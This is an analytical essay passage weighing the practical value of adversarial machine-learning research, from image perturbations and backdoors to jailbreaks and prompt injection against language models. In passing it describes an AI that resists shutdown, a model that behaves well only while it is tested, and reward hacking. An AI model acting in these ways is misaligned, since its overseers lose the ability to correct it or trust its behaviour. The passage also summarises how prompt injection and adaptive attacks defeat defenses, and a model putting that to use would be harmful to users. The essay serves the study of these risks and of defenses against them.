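All this supports the center's choice to study poisoning more than it supports the results, since the Virginia group's proofs do not apply to language models. Backdoors are also relevant to misalignment. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves well until the trigger appears, and for the same reason they could miss a misaligned model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

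### Misalignment without an attacker

The center's threat models assume that someone outside the system wants it to fail, but misalignment can occur without such a person. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. Even if nobody has altered its inputs or poisoned its training data, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off.

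The standard formula for robustness also assumes that the developers know the correct answer, *y*, and measures whether an attacker can push the model away from it. But a model can be badly misaligned and still robust in the sense that small changes to its inputs don't alter its behavior. Such a model would pursue the wrong aim consistently, whatever anyone did to its inputs, and a test that only checked for changes in behavior would not detect the problem.

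Those who count adversarial robustness as part of AI safety can reply that worst-case testing is useful with or without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying adversarial examples: to protect a system from real attackers, and to learn how badly it can behave. For the second reason, an engineer might look for the conditions most likely to make a self-driving car crash without expecting anyone to create them on purpose. Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots mainly for this reason too. They add that if a sufficiently advanced model could threaten humanity, a single input that made it misaligned would be devastating.

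This is a good reply when testers can recognize bad behavior. In the chatbot experiments, the team could do so by looking for words on a list. Such a check is much harder to write for advice that is subtly against the user's interests. A capable model might also detect that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over. FAR.AI considered that possible for a model with long-term goals but thought it would be difficult, since the model might know little about the tests and could not practice on them.

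The reward-error argument holds up better against the objection than the jailbreak argument does. In reward hacking, the developers' own training process searches for errors in the reward, and the errors it finds can change what the model learns to pursue. A jailbreak can succeed without changing the model's aims, so it is evidence more about misuse than about misalignment.

### McDaniel's emphasis and the turn to language models

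McDaniel has described the danger mostly in terms of attackers. Before a public discussion of AI, he told the Wisconsin Alumni Association that he wanted viewers to remember that "AI is fragile and breaks" and that people who would harm users can exploit this. In November 2024 he gave a lecture at the University of Illinois on the field's past ten years. Its abstract, in the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), is about misuse by adversaries and how threat models have changed.

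His remarks in the Wisconsin Alumni Association's *An Undiscovered Country* are broader. He thinks people are prudent to distrust AI because it will serve the companies that make it ahead of its users, and he advises against listening to "the evangelists or the naysayers". His concern is a conflict between companies and their customers, which does not depend on a model having aims that its developers never intended.

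McDaniel's research has moved closer to the concerns of AI safety. The publication list on his website, which runs to May 2025, has about twenty works from 2024 and 2025, and four of them are on language models. One presents an automated method for discovering jailbreaks. Another presents a defense against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. A third is about whether watermarks can reveal that someone has copied a model, which continues the award's work on theft. Most of the rest are on other subjects, such as cloud storage and online privacy.

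The fourth, *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), comes from McDaniel's own group at Madison, and Sheatsley and Pauley are among its co-authors. It argues that alignment training embeds a safety classifier inside a language model, and it presents a way to assess how robust that alignment is. This makes the robustness of alignment a question about a classifier under attack, which McDaniel's group had studied for years. "Alignment" here means following guidelines such as refusing unsafe requests, so a model could be perfectly aligned in this sense under every attack and still have been trained toward the wrong goal.

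## The case that adversarial-example research had little practical value

Critics of adversarial-example research say that real attackers do not behave as researchers assume, that the defenses fail, and that the move to language models has made these problems worse. The critics discussed here were writing about the field, not the center, though some had worked with its members and one, David Evans, led its work at Virginia.

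### Attackers with no need for subtlety

Three months before the foundation announced the center, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues published *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make changes too small for anyone to notice, and did not find a convincing one. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to fool copyright-detection software, but viewers will put up with visible changes such as cropping. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

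Gilmer and colleagues also tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits, which was then the best defense of its kind. When they altered only the background and left the digit easy to read, the network got every image wrong. Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had helped make small changes the standard test, was a co-author. The group wrote that the 2014 paper had used small changes as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems, and that so far this had not happened.

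They group together roughly 70 papers as examples of the problem, including work by six of the seven researchers who went on to lead the center, all except Chaudhuri. They discuss three cases in detail: a stop-sign attack that Song co-wrote, a check-fraud scenario from a paper by Papernot, McDaniel, Jha and others, and a malware defense that McDaniel co-wrote. All this work came before the award, so the criticism applies more to the thinking behind the center than to its results.

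Some of the people involved already had doubts. In a talk that May, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) called the usual cap on the size of a change a "very unnatural limit on adversary strength". For malware, he preferred a definition based only on how the altered program behaves. He also compared the field to alchemy, which was wrong and unsuccessful but led to modern chemistry. That October, Papernot (2018) complained in *A Marauder’s Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that most recent work ignored the resources an attack requires, probably because images are so easy to alter.

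Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. Their two search terms for attacks of this kind returned only two and six entries. They then looked at phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that a security company's image-based detector had trouble classifying in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks, such as a blurred or cropped company logo, and phishers had used similar tricks for decades.

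This is good evidence that crude methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, because the sample included only pages that had left the detector uncertain. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have passed it as harmless and no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody can be sure from a finished page how its author made it. They ended their February 2023 slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

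Attackers also rarely face a model on its own. Facebook's spam defenses look for automated behavior, fake accounts and suspicious activity before they check the content of a post. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, so they learn little from trying again. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that common measurement mistakes led research papers to overstate how well attacks on commercial cloud services work.

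Most researchers studied something simpler than real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% included experiments on real systems.

One reply is that an attacker does not need gradients to find the weaknesses that gradients reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats guessing as a less directed version of the same search. If so, defenders can use gradient attacks to quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might eventually find. The reply is weaker where outsiders can neither see nor query the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this is normal in network intrusion detection,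 and that resource-intensive defenses there bring little benefit.

Carlini and colleagues gave a reason for the research that does not depend on attackers. Even when a model beats people on ordinary inputs, small changes to those inputs can often reduce it to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way than people do. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to this motive, but suggested that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security.

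The center addressed part of this criticism itself. In its work on domain constraints, it measured how often attacks produce impossible inputs, and it helped start a conference where critics could present their work. Apruzzese and colleagues presented their paper at the first meeting. In *SoK*, a paper for the second meeting, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), including Evans, called for more realistic tests of black-box attacks. McDaniel also wrote in a talk abstract that the demands of real systems sometimes refute accepted wisdom about threats and defenses.

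### Defenses that kept failing

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defense's own paper had set for the attacker. Song had co-written the paper on one of the seven, a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its accuracy under attack fell to 5%. By July, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defenses that were weaker than their inventors reported.

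Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. In one way this was a worse result, because the researchers who built these defenses had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test.

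Adversarial training survived the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, who measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, about what its developers had reported. Defenses have improved since then, but slowly. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests defended models with a standard set of attacks that can shift each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% when the images are unaltered. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

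After years of work on small, simple pictures, the best defended model still misclassifies a quarter of them under attack, and it makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model when there is no attack. The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures is greater on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, where the ten most robust models average 77.9%, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model.

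Whether a defense is worth this cost depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose that the ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked picture wrong, that all mistakes are equally costly, and that a share *q* of the pictures come from attackers. The robust model is then more accurate overall when

$$75.28\,q + 93.6\,(1-q) > 99.5\,(1-q)$$

This holds when *q* is above about 7.3%. A spam filter could easily face attackers that often, but an app that sorts holiday photographs probably would not. The threshold is lower if an attacker's success does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

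Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could also leave the pictures alone and wait for the model to make a mistake. With these error rates, that would take about 16 random pictures on average for the robust model and 200 for the ordinary one. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed on this point and argued in a separate passage of the same paper that, for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models.

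The broken defenses did teach researchers how to recognize false robustness. An attacker who knows everything about a model should do at least as well as one who knows little, and an attacker who can change an input without limit should always succeed. If test results differ, the attack was too weak to test the defense. Researchers can apply these checks to any defense, including those for systems developed since 2018.

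### What a proof covers

Athalye and colleagues left certified defenses, including the one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, out of their study. These defenses come with proofs, which makes them the best answer to the complaint that attackers eventually break every defense.

Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, extends such proofs to large networks because it relies only on the network's outputs, not its internal workings. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. A small change to the original picture barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

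Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. Measure the length of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. No change shorter than *R* can then alter the result, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spread this change evenly could shift each value by about 0.012, or 3 steps out of 255. The 8 steps that RobustBench permits add up to a length of 1.74. To guarantee safety against every change of that length with the same noise, the network would have to give the same answer on about 99.97% of the copies.

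The guarantee is only that the answer will not change, and the answer may have been wrong to begin with. It does not cover rotated pictures, new backgrounds or poisoned training data. The defender can only estimate *p* from a sample of copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is false. Running the network on every copy is slow, and the noise makes the network less accurate.

Attackers can also evade certified defenses, without contradicting the proofs behind them, by making changes larger than the proofs cover. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes one such attack, called Shadow Attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defense yet combines provable guarantees with practical robustness and the ability to work at scale.

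### The move to language models

A proof of this kind needs a limit on what the attacker can do, and there is no obvious limit to choose for a chatbot. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is one of several reasons the field is no longer making meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, had helped break many of the image defenses.

An attack on an image classifier succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer from a language model, so researchers often use another language model as the judge, which can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attacks itself. Companies also change their models without saying so, which makes it hard to repeat a test. Automated searches had been better than people at finding the worst image attacks, but when Rando and colleagues wrote, skilled people were still better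 than automated searches at finding jailbreaks.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues urged researchers to leave the toy problem of small image changes and study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues give partly the opposite advice. They see value in exposing real weaknesses when the harm is clear, but for scientific understanding they prefer narrow, well-defined problems like small image changes. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on those, there is little hope for the vaguer ones. On this view, the center's narrow experiments and theorems were sensible research even if nobody could use the results directly.

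Published defenses for language models have failed much as the image defenses did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent will read, so that the agent acts against its user. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defenses had success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

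Nasr and colleagues think researchers had overlooked the lessons of the image work about adaptive testing. They judge such testing to be in a worse state for language models than it was for images a decade earlier. This supports the older research, since its main lesson was correct and people who ignored it got misleading results. Its tools carried over less well, because gradient-based attacks were still unreliable on text, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommended other methods.

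Prompt injection is a fairer test of the field's practical value than altered photographs. The attacker has an obvious motive, such as stealing private data, and success is easy to measure because the agent either sends the data or doesn't. Rando and colleagues note that simple handwritten instructions often work, which fits the evidence from phishing that attackers can succeed without sophisticated methods. But Nasr and colleagues used benchmarks and a contest, and gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Their results are strong evidence that the defenses can fail, but they don't measure how often criminals defeat the agents people use.

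Companies' own safeguards may resist attacks better. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are filters that screen a user's messages and the model's answers. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests. In a later public challenge to break an improved version, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

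Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards protect users and that newer models may well be harder to attack. They object that most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack, and that complicated, secret safeguards are hard for outsiders to test.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what attackers will do next. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers use the cheapest method that works, so few will bother with anything clever while blurred logos still get through. If so, investigators will keep finding crude tricks. Defenders of the research expect attackers to improve once companies block the crude tricks or automated searches become cheap. In that case, security companies should start to see attacks that nobody could plausibly have made by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule this out.

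The two sides also value partial protection differently. A spam filter that stops 99% of spam is a good filter, but a safeguard against helping someone build a weapon may need to work every time. People who care mainly about the average case can point to models that are getting harder to attack. Rando and colleagues care about the worst case, and if they are right, new defenses will keep failing whenever skilled outsiders have the time and access to adapt to them. A language-model defense that survived several years of such attacks would be good evidence against them.

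The two sides also disagree about whether work on a toy problem eventually proves useful. Supporters of the image research would expect defenses against small changes to help against other attacks as well. So far the evidence favors Gilmer and colleagues. Adversarial training is still the most dependable defense against small changes to images, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that its protection does not transfer from one threat model to another.
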